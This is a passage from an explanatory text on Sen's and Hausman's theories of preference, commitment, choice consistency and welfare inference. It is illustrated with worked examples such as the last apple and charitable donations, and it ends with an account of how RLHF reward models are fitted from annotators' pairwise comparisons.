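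This game differs from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because two people who care only about their own money would both take $100 and be better off than if both had cooperated. For anyone who values the donation at more than $30, it is an assurance game, because giving up $30 achieves something only if the other player does too. *Homo cooperans*, a Frankfurt School article about the study, reports that people on average expected only 47 percent of others in their country to cooperate. Someone who shared that belief and valued the donation at $50 would expect to gain 0.47 × $50 = $23.50 by giving up $30, so she should take the $100. If she had known the true rate, she would have expected to gain 0.69 × $50 = $34.50 and cooperated.

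Since 69 percent cooperated despite this pessimism, many may have valued the donation at well over $30 or felt they should do their part regardless. Being generous may also have been easy because any given choice had only about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting. The researchers planned to pay people in only one of 114 countries, and only one in ten participants there.

### Could an experiment settle it?

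Nora's choice in a single game can't show whether Sen's or Hausman's description is right, because each can describe any choice she makes. An experimenter can learn more by giving the same people other choices. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), people chose how much to contribute in a two-person dilemma and then played a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another who has no say. People who contributed more also gave away more. There is nothing to reciprocate in a dictator game, so this suggests many cooperators care about what the other person gets.

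But a substantial number of people in the same experiment contributed exactly half, even when the researchers changed how much good a contribution did. That looks more like following a rule about sharing. The same rule could explain why someone gives money away in a dictator game, so the correlation between the two games isn't decisive.

A better test would separate what Nora does from what happens. Suppose she and Ravi both choose to cooperate, but the computer mistakenly records her choice as "defect", so she gets $5 and he gets nothing. If she wanted Ravi to have his $4, or thought an equal split was a better result, she should be sorry. If she only wanted to follow a rule of reciprocity, she did so and can be pleased about the extra dollar. The experimenter could offer her a chance to undo the payment at her own expense and see whether she takes it.

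Suppose she keeps the $5. Then Sen is right that she didn't cooperate because she preferred the payments of $4 each. But Hausman can divide the outcomes more finely, as he could in the garden, so that (D, C) appears twice in her total ranking:

1. get $5 through a computer error
2. get $4 each by cooperating
3. get $5 by choosing to defect

This ranking explains why Nora cooperates and why she is pleased about the error. We would therefore learn a lot about her motives from the experiment, but it wouldn't settle whether to call all of them preferences.

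## Does following a norm break the consistency conditions of choice theory?

Hausman could fit both Nora's behaviour in the garden and her reaction to the computer error into one ranking by dividing her options more finely. But if a theorist may do this whenever somebody's choices don't fit a ranking, it is hard to see how any choices could fail to fit. Sen's example of a polite dinner guest shows why economists sometimes need to divide options, and what they could do instead.

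### Two consistency conditions

Nora's choices about donating satisfied what Sen calls condition α, which requires someone who chooses an option from a menu to still choose it when other options are removed. The best option on a menu should still be the best when there are fewer alternatives, just as the tallest woman in a country is also the tallest woman in her own town. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, call this Chernoff's condition and find it highly plausible at first sight.

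Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who chooses *x* and rejects *y* from one menu must not choose *y* from any other menu that contains *x*.

If a person picks exactly one option from every possible menu, she satisfies both α and the weak axiom or neither. If she finds several options acceptable, she can satisfy α but violate the weak axiom. Suppose Omar is happy with either coffee or tea when those are the only drinks, but will accept only coffee when there is also juice. He satisfies α, because the coffee he chooses from the larger menu is still acceptable on the smaller one. He violates the weak axiom, because he rejects tea in favour of coffee on one menu and accepts both on the other.

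Economists use consistency conditions both as standards of rationality and as predictions about what people will do. Sen's example mainly concerns their use as standards.

### The last apple

At a dinner, the fruit basket reaches Nora with one apple in it. She would like the apple, but she doesn't want to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Let *x* be taking nothing, *y* taking a certain apple and *z* taking the other apple:

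- *c*({*x*, *y*}) = *x*
- *c*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = *y*

These two choices violate both conditions, and no single ranking of the three options fits them.

| | What Nora's other choice implies | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Condition α | She takes *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}, so she must take *y* from {*x*, *y*}. | She takes *x*. |
| Weak axiom | She takes *x* and rejects *y* from {*x*, *y*}, so she must not take *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. | She takes *y*. |
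| A single ranking | Her choice from {*x*, *y*} requires *x* ≻ *y*. | Her choice from {*x*, *y*, *z*} requires *y* ≻ *x*. |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that cases like this violate an even weaker condition, which forbids only a complete reversal. Nora could find *y* just as acceptable as *x* on the larger menu without violating it, but she reverses her choice completely.

Sen first presents the choices only as letters, and they look inconsistent. Once we learn about the apples, they look sensible. He concludes that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", because whether two choices conflict depends on what the person is trying to do. If Nora had only wanted to eat as much fruit as she could, leaving the apple would have been a mistake.

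Norms of fairness, like table manners, can lead someone to violate α. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of an arbitrator in 1957. In a version with money, he has to divide $100 between two people, either of whom could get all of it. He gives them $50 each. Then he learns that the first person can't legally receive more than $50. An equal split is still possible, but it would now give the first person the most he could get and leave the second $50 short of his maximum. The arbitrator therefore gives the first person $40 and the second $60, so that both are somewhat disappointed. He has rejected an equal split from the smaller menu after choosing it from the larger one. He applies the same idea of fairness both times, though one may disagree with it.

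### Tea and cocaine

In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she accepts rather than stay at home. If he had also offered cocaine, she would have stayed at home. Her choices also violate α, because she chooses staying at home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this as a choice under uncertainty. The guest ranks what might happen to her, and "tea" could turn out in two ways. Suppose the outcomes are worth this much to her:

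- tea in a house without cocaine: 10
- staying at home: 4
- tea in a house where people take cocaine: 0
- taking cocaine: −5

If the acquaintance offers only tea, she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that his house is free of cocaine. Tea is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 to her, so she accepts. Once he also offers cocaine, she knows the house has it, and tea is worth 0 to her. The values she places on the outcomes are the same in both cases, and only her beliefs have changed.

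Luce and Raiffa have a similar example about a restaurant. A customer orders fish when the menu lists only steak and fish. The waiter then says that there are also snails and frog's legs, and the customer switches to steak. He thinks only good restaurants serve those dishes, and he trusts only good restaurants to cook steak.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases from the apple case by asking whether we can say what the person cares about without mentioning the menu. The customer wants a well-cooked steak, and whether a steak is well cooked doesn't depend on what else the restaurant serves. But we can't explain why taking the last apple is rude without mentioning that there are no others.

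We can also tell the cases apart by supposing that the person got the information in some other way. If a friend had told the guest about the cocaine beforehand, she would have stayed at home whatever the acquaintance offered, and her choices would have been consistent. Nora already knows everything relevant about the apples, so telling her about them would not change her choices.

Hausman can easily explain the tea case by the guest's beliefs, as he did with Tony and the pizzerias. The apple is harder for him because he also assumes context independence, and Nora seems to rank taking the apple above taking nothing in one context and below it in another.

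### Describing the options more finely

Whether Nora takes one apple out of two or the only apple, she ends up with an apple. Sen calls such an end result a culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes how it came about, such as who chose and what else was available. If we describe Nora's options this way, taking an apple becomes two options, and she ranks them like this:

1. take an apple and leave another
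2. take nothing
3. take the last apple

This ranking fits both of her choices. They no longer violate α, because what she takes from the basket with two apples isn't available in the basket with one. Hausman reasons the same way in his example of bread with and without butter.

A description may have to include more than the menu. In a story that Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, adapts from Sen's examples, a guest called Mike faces four situations:

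| Situation | Mike's menu | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| There are two apples on the plate. | apple, another apple, nothing | takes an apple |
| The host hands him the last apple. | apple, nothing | takes it |
| There is one apple on the plate. | apple, nothing | takes nothing |
| A drunk guest hands him the last apple and shouts "to hell with good manners". | apple, nothing | declines |

The menu is the same in the last three situations, but Mike takes the apple in only one. A theorist who knew only the menus couldn't explain this. Sen's comprehensive outcomes can include who offered Mike the apple and what other people will think of him. Mike may want to look like a good guest when the host offers it, and may not want to be associated with the drunk when the drunk offers it.

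Sen was sceptical about redefining the options. In a passage Jullien quotes, he calls this "quite hopeless in invoking inter-menu consistency", especially if the definitions change whenever the menu does. Condition α compares a person's choices from two menus, so it applies only when the same option appears on both. If an apple from a basket of two always counts as a different option from an apple from a basket of three, α places no restriction on how the person chooses from the two baskets.

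Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid this by dividing an option only where a norm gives a reason to. They ask whether choosing an apple from one basket differs, in the respects relevant to the norm, from choosing it from another. For someone who avoids taking the last apple, taking one of two apples differs from taking the only one. But it doesn't differ from taking one of three, so taking one of two and taking one of three remain the same option. If Nora took an apple from a basket of two and took nothing from a basket of three, she would still be inconsistent.

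### Does anyone rank options like these?

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, doubts that people have preferences among such finely described options. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her flatmate can't account for both choices by ranking coffee against tea, so he has to include the meeting in the description of the options. To account for her choices on other mornings, he may also have to include how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is in a hurry and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

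Suppose that on a quiet morning, still half asleep, she thinks of coffee and makes some. She has never considered the option "coffee on a day without an important meeting, when I am not late, and there is enough milk". She just likes the taste of coffee. She would have made tea if there had been a meeting, so her choices fit a ranking of the finely described options, but she seems to have no such ranking in mind. Thoma concludes that economists should treat preferences over such options as descriptions of what people choose. They can then use the pattern of choices to infer the simpler attitudes that explain it, such as liking coffee or wanting to stay calm.

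She adds that a finely described preference explains very little, even when someone has one. If a child swaps one picture card for another, we can say that he preferred having the new card, described in every detail, but we still don't know whether he wanted it because of the dragon on it or despite the dragon.

Hausman replies that context independence is an idealization. To explain why Thoma drank tea, her flatmate only has to distinguish mornings when staying calm matters from mornings when it doesn't. These descriptions are still coarse, and he will be wrong if she drinks tea on a quiet morning because she has a sore throat. But he can still use them where sore throats are irrelevant. Hausman also says that defining preferences by choices doesn't help, because the flatmate has seen only that Thoma drank coffee one day and tea the next, and those descriptions are just as coarse.

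Nora's case fits Hausman's view well. People teach their children about "taking the last apple", so it isn't a description that only a theorist would think of, and Nora surely has an attitude towards it. Mike's case fits Thoma's view better. He has probably never compared accepting the last apple from a shouting drunk with going without, and he may go straight from feeling embarrassed to saying no. Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that influences choice, but if Mike had no such ranking, it can't have influenced him. Hausman can still say that the ranking is a useful model of what Mike does, but that brings him rather close to Thoma's view.

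### A different ranking for each menu

Instead of dividing the options, an economist can let the ranking change. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen allows a person's preferences to depend on the menu and on who does the choosing. Nora's options are still *x*, *y* and *z*, but she now has two rankings:

- when the menu is {*x*, *y*}: *x* ≻ *y*
- when the menu is {*x*, *y*, *z*}: *y* ≻ *z* ≻ *x*

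If the host chooses for her, she may have a third ranking, with *y* above *x* even when *y* is the last apple. On each occasion she picks the option she ranks highest at the time.

This description fits the way people talk. Nora might well say she would rather not have the apple if it's the last one. But the description contradicts Hausman's axiom of context independence.

Preferences can also vary with the menu without anybody being able to tell from the choices. Jullien reports a theorem of Sen's on this point. If a person's preferences don't depend on the menu, her choices won't either, but the converse is false. Suppose that whenever Nora thinks about donating (*d*), she feels frugal and ranks saving (*s*) above a weekend by the sea (*w*). When donating isn't an option, the feeling goes away:

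- when *d* is on the menu: *d* ≻ *s* ≻ *w*, leaving out whichever option is missing
- when the menu is {*w*, *s*}: *w* ≻ *s*

She donates whenever she can and otherwise spends the weekend at the sea. An economist would conclude that she always ranks the options *d* ≻ *w* ≻ *s*, although when all three are available she ranks saving above the weekend. So passing the consistency tests doesn't show that someone has a single ranking.

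### Forbidden choices

Bossert and Suzumura keep one ranking and leave the options as they are. They represent a norm as a list *N* of pairs (*S*, *w*), each meaning that the norm forbids choosing option *w* from menu *S*. Options on a menu that are not forbidden are admissible, and every menu must have at least one.

A person's choices are *N*-rationalizable if there is a relation ≽ such that, from every menu, she chooses exactly those admissible options that rank at least as high under ≽ as every admissible option. If the list *N* is empty, this is the ordinary definition of rationalizable choice.

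For the apple, the list needs only one pair, *N* = {({*x*, *y*}, *y*)}. We can then check whether the ranking *y* ≻ *z* ≻ *x* fits Nora's choices:

- From {*x*, *y*}, the norm forbids *y*. Only *x* is admissible, so she takes nothing.
- From {*x*, *y*, *z*}, the norm forbids nothing. She ranks *y* highest, so she takes that apple.

This ranking fits both, and it is complete and transitive. We would expect it from someone who likes apples and slightly prefers one of these two. If she liked them equally, the ranking would be *y* ∼ *z* ≻ *x*, and she would be willing to take either.

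Bossert and Suzumura also limit what a choice reveals to the options that the norm allows. When Nora chooses *x* (taking nothing) from {*x*, *y*}, an ordinary revealed preference theorist infers that she ranks *x* above *y*. On their account, her choice reveals nothing about how she ranks the two, because *y* was inadmissible. They prove that a complete and transitive ranking fits a person's choices exactly when those choices pass a modified consistency test. Suppose her choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she ranks an admissible option at least as high as every other admissible option on a menu. To pass the test, she must be willing to choose that option from that menu.

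### Turning constraints into preferences

Sen had a similar idea in his 1997 paper. Bossert and Suzumura report that he describes a person who first restricts herself to a permissible subset *K*(*S*) of the menu *S*. She then chooses a maximal option from that subset, meaning one she doesn't rank below any other permissible option. Nora won't consider the last apple, so *K*({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*}, but *K*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) is the whole menu.

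In section 6 of the paper, Sen proves that such self-imposed constraints can always be turned into preferences. Whatever someone chooses by maximizing within a constraint, she could also have chosen by maximizing an "as if" preference over the whole menu. We can construct one by leaving the order of the permissible options unchanged and moving every impermissible option below them:

| Menu | Nora's own ranking | Permissible | "As if" ranking |
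|---|---|---|---|
| {*x*, *y*} | *y* ≻ *x* | *x* | *x* ≻ *y* |
| {*x*, *y*, *z*} | *y* ≻ *z* ≻ *x* | *x*, *y*, *z* | *y* ≻ *z* ≻ *x* |

In each row, the highest option in the last column is the highest permissible option in the second.

The theorem seems to support Hausman, who wants the ranking to include everything that influences a choice, but the "as if" ranking of *x* and *y* changes with the menu, so it isn't a total ranking of the three original options. Hausman can still get a total ranking by treating the last apple as a separate option. The theorem also doesn't show that Nora really prefers taking nothing to taking the apple. The "as if" ranking leads to the same choices but leaves out the fact that she wanted the apple.

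### Repairs that fit anything

All these repairs account for Nora's choices at dinner, but each can also account for any other choices unless we limit it.

If we describe every option by its whole menu, "taking *y* from {*x*, *y*}" and "taking *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}" are different options, and no option appears on two menus. We can then make a single ranking that puts everything a person chooses above everything she doesn't, so whatever she chooses from a menu will be its highest-ranked option.

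If the ranking may change freely with the menu, we can do the same thing separately for each menu.

A list of forbidden choices doesn't by itself rule out any pattern of choice either. Bossert and Suzumura deliberately allow any such list that leaves something admissible on every menu, although they don't recommend arbitrary norms. So we can take any set of choices and let the norm forbid whatever the person didn't choose from each menu, which leaves only what she chose admissible. If we also say that she is indifferent among all the options, her choices are *N*-rationalizable, even if she made them completely at random.

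We can count how many ways of choosing each approach rules out. Suppose Nora chooses one option from each of the menus {*x*, *y*, *z*}, {*x*, *y*}, {*x*, *z*} and {*y*, *z*}. On the last menu, the host insists that she take one of the two apples. She could choose in 24 ways, as with her menus for donating.

| Approach | Patterns that fit |
|---|---|
| one ranking of *x*, *y* and *z* | 6 |
| taking the last apple is a separate option | 16 |
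| one ranking, with a norm against taking the last apple | 4 |
| every option is described by its whole menu | 24 |
| the ranking can change freely with the menu | 24 |
| one ranking, with any norm | 24 |

Let *x* be taking nothing, and let *y* and *z* each be taking a particular apple. The norm against taking the last apple forbids Nora to choose *y* from {*x*, *y*} or *z* from {*x*, *z*}, so she must take nothing from either menu. That leaves 3 × 2 = 6 possible combinations of choices from {*x*, *y*, *z*} and {*y*, *z*}. A single ranking rules out the two in which she takes one apple from {*x*, *y*, *z*} and the other from {*y*, *z*}.

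When the norm is specified, the theory is stricter than ordinary choice theory. It allows the pattern in Sen's example but rules out taking the last apple.

If an economist treats taking the last apple as a separate option but doesn't say where the guest ranks it, 16 patterns of choice fit. The same two combinations of choices from {*x*, *y*, *z*} and {*y*, *z*} are ruled out, leaving four. Each of these can go with any of the 2 × 2 = 4 ways to choose from the baskets with one apple. She could even rank taking the last apple first, if she enjoyed depriving the other guests. Only four patterns fit if the economist adds that she ranks it below taking nothing.

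An economist can always explain a set of choices if he infers the norm from them, but he may fail if he decides on the norm beforehand.

### What will she take next time?

Suppose an economist has seen Nora leave the apple when the basket held only one, and take an apple when it held two. At the next dinner, the basket holds one apple and three pears. She likes apples better than pears, and pears better than nothing. What will she take?

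He can't tell from her earlier choices. Describing the options more finely doesn't help until he knows whether this counts as taking the last apple, since there is plenty of other fruit. If her ranking varies with the menu, he has no ranking for this one. Bossert and Suzumura's list does imply an answer if he takes it literally. The only pair on it concerns a basket with a single apple, so the norm forbids nothing here and Nora will take the apple. But nobody learns manners as a list of baskets. She follows some rule that also covers baskets she has never seen, and several rules fit what he has observed:

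| Basket | Never take the last piece of fruit | Never take the last fruit of its kind | Never take the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| one apple (observed) | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| two apples (observed) | apple | apple | apple |
| one apple, three pears | apple | pear | pear |
| one apple, one pear | apple | nothing | pear |

Once he knows the rule, he can predict her choice with any of the repairs. He can treat whatever the rule forbids as a separate option and rank it below taking nothing, let her ranking change on the menus where the rule applies, or list the forbidden choices.

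He could try to find out by watching her choose from more baskets, but other rules will always fit those choices too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a possible convention that applies only to mangoes, and only when older people are at the table. It's much easier to ask Nora, or to find out what people in her circle consider rude. He could also watch how she reacts when somebody else takes the last pear.

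He usually can't derive the rule from her own ranking either. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner tried something like this in 1996 with the rule of never taking the uniquely largest piece. In their formalization, a person takes her second-best option unless several are tied for best. Bossert and Suzumura object that this makes no sense for a basket with one apple and one orange. Nora's preference for apples is no reason for her to take the orange out of politeness, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

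He also needs to know what Nora believes. If she thinks there are more apples in the kitchen, she may take the one in the basket without feeling that she has broken a rule. Thoma can accept this, because she already allows economists to describe options as the person choosing sees them. But he can't infer Nora's beliefs about the kitchen from her choice, any more than he can infer her manners.

A different example shows how much depends on the motive. Bossert and Suzumura mention a case of Sen's in which a government bans every newspaper except its own. Someone who would have picked the government paper from a full newsstand now refuses to read it. Let *x* be reading nothing, *y* the government paper and *z* an independent one, and her choices look exactly like Nora's:

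- *c*({*x*, *y*}) = *x*
- *c*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = *y*

Now suppose the government starts a second paper of its own. The reader will probably go on refusing, because she is protesting against censorship. If she were like Nora, who takes an apple as soon as there is another one, she would start reading again. An economist who had only the letters would have no reason to expect the two to behave differently.

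These cases support Sen's claim that choices alone can't show whether somebody is consistent. They count against revealed preference theory but not against Hausman. He and Sen both need to know about Nora's manners, but they disagree about whether to include them in her preference ranking. If Hausman places "take the last apple" below "take nothing" in that ranking, he still has to decide where to place "take the last apple when the host hands it over". An economist who keeps her liking for apples separate from the norm already knows that she likes the apple better than nothing, and can predict that she will accept it if he knows that the norm doesn't apply when the host is offering.

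## What does a committed choice show about the chooser's welfare?

When Nora leaves the last apple in the basket, an economist who sees only her choice might infer that she is better off without it. Sen and Hausman would object to different steps in that inference.

According to Sen, the economist has learned something about Nora's choice ranking but has mistaken that ranking for her ranking by expected advantage. Sen writes in *Rational Fools* that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

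Hausman would let the economist infer that Nora prefers to leave the apple, provided the economist knows what she believed about her options. But he would object to inferring her welfare from that preference, because her total ranking depends on her manners as well as on how well off she expects to be.

On either view, Nora can also be wrong about what will benefit her. In the chapter *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2011) discusses a claim by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that a policy is better for someone if and only if she would choose it. This would follow if people ranked their options by how much they expected to benefit, always chose what they ranked highest, and those expectations were correct. Nora violates the first assumption even if she never makes a mistake.

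Fumagalli (2025) points out in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that some economists avoid the problem by using "welfare" merely as a technical term for a person's preference ranking. Nora's "welfare" is then higher by definition when she leaves the apple, but we still don't know whether leaving it was good for her.

### Two donors

Suppose the group that helps prisoners sends out a new appeal, and Nora and Omar each have $100 to spare. They can donate it (*d*), spend it at a restaurant (*r*) or save it (*s*). As before, donating would help Omar sleep, while Nora would get only a mild satisfaction from it. In dollars, the options are worth this much to their own welfare:

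| | Omar | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| donate | 130 | 20 |
| restaurant | 110 | 110 |
| save | 100 | 100 |

Omar donates out of sympathy and Nora out of commitment. By donating instead of going to the restaurant, Omar gains 130 − 110 = 20 dollars' worth of welfare, while Nora loses 110 − 20 = 90 dollars' worth.

Suppose also that each of them would donate whenever possible and would otherwise go to the restaurant. They then choose the same option from every menu made up of these three options, so both have the choice ranking *d* ≻ *r* ≻ *s*. If the economist treats that as a welfare ranking, he is right about Omar and wrong about Nora, and he could not discover the error by observing more of their choices among these options.

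He might try to learn more by finding out the most each of them would pay for the same help to the prisoners. Suppose Omar would pay $130 and Nora $250. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson 2009) criticizes cost-benefit analysis for relying on figures like these. Cost-benefit analysis treats people's willingness to pay as an indicator of their preferences, then measures their welfare by how far those preferences are satisfied. By that measure, Nora benefits almost twice as much from the donation as Omar, although she actually benefits less than a sixth as much.

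The economist could also offer each of them a $40 filter that blocks all news about prisons. If Omar only wants to stop worrying, he will buy it, because his peace of mind and the remaining $60 are together worth $130 + $60 = $190 to him. The filter does nothing for Nora, so she still donates.

This tells the economist something about their motives, but he still can't be sure about their welfare. Suppose their neighbour Ada would be as relieved by donating as Omar, but would donate even if she weren't, because she shares Nora's views on torture. She won't buy the filter because she thinks it would be wrong to look away. She would also pay at most $250 to help the prisoners:

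| | For her or his own welfare | On principle | Would pay at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | $130 | $0 | $130 |
| Ada | $130 | $120 | $250 |
| Nora | $20 | $230 | $250 |

Ada and Nora have made the same choices, but donating leaves Ada better off than the restaurant would, while it leaves Nora worse off. An economist who knows only that both would pay $250 can't tell how much of that amount reflects their own welfare.

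He could tell them apart by offering them sleeping pills, which Ada would buy and Nora wouldn't. But to learn about Ada's welfare from this, he has to assume that she buys the pills for her own comfort. That assumption is reasonable for sleeping pills, but not for donations.

### Asking about feelings

Psychologists have other ways to find out how people are doing. Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* describes the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people summarize the previous day's events and report the intensity of their feelings in nine categories. If the donors did this before and after giving, Omar and Ada should report much less distress afterwards, while Nora's reports should hardly change.

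Such reports have their own problems. Nora can't report on the dinner she didn't have, so the economist has to estimate how much she would have enjoyed it, perhaps from earlier dinners. Fanciullo also warns in *On Sense and Preference* that people are often mistaken about their own mental states, especially their feelings.

Surveys of life satisfaction would probably be less useful here. One that Hersch quotes asks people how satisfied they are with their lives "all things considered". A donation of $100 is unlikely to change Nora's answer much, and if it did, she might be counting her satisfaction at having done the right thing. The economist would again be unable to separate her own welfare from the total.

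### When preferences are evidence

Hausman and McPherson don't want economists to stop drawing conclusions about welfare from preferences. They deny that an option is good for a person *because* she prefers it, but they think her preference can be evidence that it is good for her. A high reading on a thermometer is similarly evidence of a fever without being what the fever consists in. Hersch lists three conditions under which economists may use choices as evidence in this way:

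- The person has true beliefs about what her options are.
- She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
- She is choosing for her own benefit.

Someone who drinks a glass of water without knowing that it contains arsenic doesn't meet the first condition. In another of Hersch's examples, a person knows about the arsenic and drinks it anyway, because only her death will convince the authorities that the water supply for millions of people is poisoned. She is well informed and judges correctly that dying is bad for her, but she isn't choosing for her own benefit. The same is true of someone who is mildly hungry and gives her sandwich to a starving stranger.

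Hersch also mentions a smoker who knows she would be better off quitting but is too weak-willed to do it. She violates the same condition as the person who gives away her sandwich, but not out of commitment.

If Omar is right about how much better he will sleep, he meets all three conditions, so his donation is good evidence that donating was better for him. Nora and Ada don't meet the third condition, so the economist shouldn't conclude from their choices that donating was good for them. He shouldn't conclude that it was bad for them either, since Ada benefited.

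Hausman makes a similar point about the everyday sense of "prefer", in which Nora would prefer going to the sea to keeping her promise to Omar. If her welfare consisted in getting what she prefers in this sense, keeping the promise would automatically make her worse off. Hausman objects that although doing the right thing may not always be good for people, it shouldn't always be bad for those who would prefer something else. He concludes that anyone who defines welfare by preference should at least use total rankings, though he rejects such definitions himself.

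On Sen's narrow definition, a committed choice always involves an expected loss of welfare. But this doesn't help the economist, because he would have to know that Nora expected a loss before he could call her choice committed in that sense.

### How can an economist tell?

To check the conditions, an economist needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment adds to welfare and illness reduces it. We don't need a philosophical theory to know these things.

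Hersch asks why economists should bother with choices if they already have the platitudes. He answers on Hausman's behalf that platitudes show in what kinds of situations people judge well and look after themselves. Economists can then rely on people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as deciding whether cotton or polyester is better for school uniforms.

This works for cotton and polyester, but the appeal for prisoners is harder. Losing $100 makes a person worse off, other things being equal. An economist who relied on that platitude would be right about Nora but wrong about Omar and Ada, because they can't sleep and so other things aren't equal for them. He would have to know how the news affects each person, and he can't learn that from their donations, which were all the same.

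Hersch's main objection is that platitudes support other measures of welfare just as well as choices. Nora seems to benefit more than Omar if the economist looks at willingness to pay, but less if he looks at their reports of how they felt. Hersch says Hausman's account gives no reason to favour choices when the measures disagree. In this case, Hausman could answer that Nora wasn't choosing for her own benefit, so the economist shouldn't use her choice as a measure. The objection is more serious when all three conditions hold and the measures still disagree.

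Hausman has acknowledged that the conditions, taken together, "are often not met", as Fumagalli reports. Fumagalli adds that the account gives economists little guidance when they can't tell whether the conditions hold. An economist who knows only that Nora and Omar each gave $100 is in that position.

### Finding the self-interested part

Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that treating preferences as evidence of welfare doesn't fully solve the problem. An economist still has to identify the self-interested part of a person's preferences and then show that this part is a reliable guide to her welfare.

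To show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of welfare, an economist needs an independent way to tell how well off people are, just as we check a thermometer against one we already trust. Fumagalli, citing Sarch, argues that this is hard to do without relying on a particular theory of welfare. Hausman and McPherson again answer that ordinary knowledge about health and enjoyment is enough. That seems right for Omar, since hardly anybody would deny that he is better off when he can sleep. But Fumagalli is also right that such general claims don't help where theories of welfare disagree.

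Sen's separate orderings don't by themselves make the self-interested part of Nora's preferences easier to identify than a total ranking, which mixes it with everything else. Suppose all the economist knows about Nora is that her total ranking is *d* ≻ *r* ≻ *s*. Her welfare ranking could be any of the six strict orders of the three options, because strong enough principles could turn any of them into this total ranking. If he follows Sen instead, he writes down *d* ≻ *r* ≻ *s* as her choice ranking and leaves her welfare ranking blank. He can then see that something is missing, but he has no more information to fill it in.

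So a total ranking doesn't make it harder to infer welfare from choices, but it could make a difference when the economist asks people questions. If he asks Nora which option she prefers, taking everything into account, she will say donating. If he also asks which option would be best for her, she will say the restaurant. An economist who follows Hausman can ask both questions and call the second answer a partial ranking, but he may be more likely to stop after the first.

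Sen's orderings help more with deciding what "self-interested" means, because he keeps welfare and interests apart. Omar's two orderings are:

- welfare, including sympathy: *d* ≻ *r* ≻ *s*
- interests, leaving sympathy out: *r* ≻ *s* ≻ *d*

If the economist looks only at the second ordering, he will think Omar made a sacrifice. He has to use the first ordering to find out whether donating left Omar better off. Hausman could distinguish the same two partial rankings, but an economist who looks for "the self-interested part" may pick the wrong one.

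The economist could also go wrong by asking Nora what she would do if she had no moral views about torture. Suppose that, unlike before, she would feel guilty if she didn't donate, and that the guilt would be as bad for her as losing $100. The restaurant is then worth 110 − 100 = 10 dollars to her, saving is worth nothing, and donating is worth $20, so donating is best for her. But without her moral views she wouldn't feel guilty, and she would truthfully answer that she'd go to the restaurant. So to find her welfare ranking, the economist has to ask how each option would affect her given the commitments she has, rather than just remove those commitments from her total ranking.

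Fanciullo instead distinguishes "genuine" preferences, which depend on what a person feels attracted or averse to, from "behavioral" preferences, which reflect everything that motivates her. Someone who hates going to the dentist but goes anyway has a behavioral preference for going and a genuine preference for staying at home. Fanciullo identifies Hausman's total rankings with behavioral preferences and links welfare to genuine ones.

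This supports Sen's view that "preference" has more than one meaning, but it doesn't give Sarch the self-interested part. Nora may be enthusiastic about helping the prisoners, unlike someone on her way to the dentist. Her genuine preferences would then include helping them as well as having dinner. Fanciullo allows for such cases. He says someone who genuinely prefers to suffer a harm in another person's place gains something when she sees her wish fulfilled, but can still be worse off overall. He also thinks choices are an even less reliable measure of genuine preferences than self-reports, because people do things every day that they would genuinely prefer not to do.

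## What does a reward model trained on choices represent?

Companies that build AI chatbots also infer preferences from choices. They pay annotators to compare responses from a language model, a program that generates text. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Engineers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People often say that the scores represent human preferences, so we can ask Sen's question about which sense of "preference" they mean.

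### From comparisons to scores

Suppose Nora works as an annotator. She reads a prompt typed by a user and two responses to it, *i* and *j*. She picks one, and the company records the prompt, the response she chose and the one she rejected.

Engineers then look for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They assume that the chance of an annotator choosing *i* over *j* is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)))

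where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the scores of the two responses. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If annotators choose *i* 75 percent of the time, the difference that fits best is ln 3, or about 1.1.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons can identify only the differences between scores, so scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the same choices exactly as well as scores of 101.1 and 100. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so if a recipe scores 5 and a poem written for another user scores 3, we also can't conclude that the recipe is better.

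To build the reward model, engineers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. They read this number at the end of the response. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the model assigned Nora's choice a probability of 90 percent, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. At 10 percent, it is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. Engineers adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in score.

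The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original language model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same procedure, with the same formula and penalty, for diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

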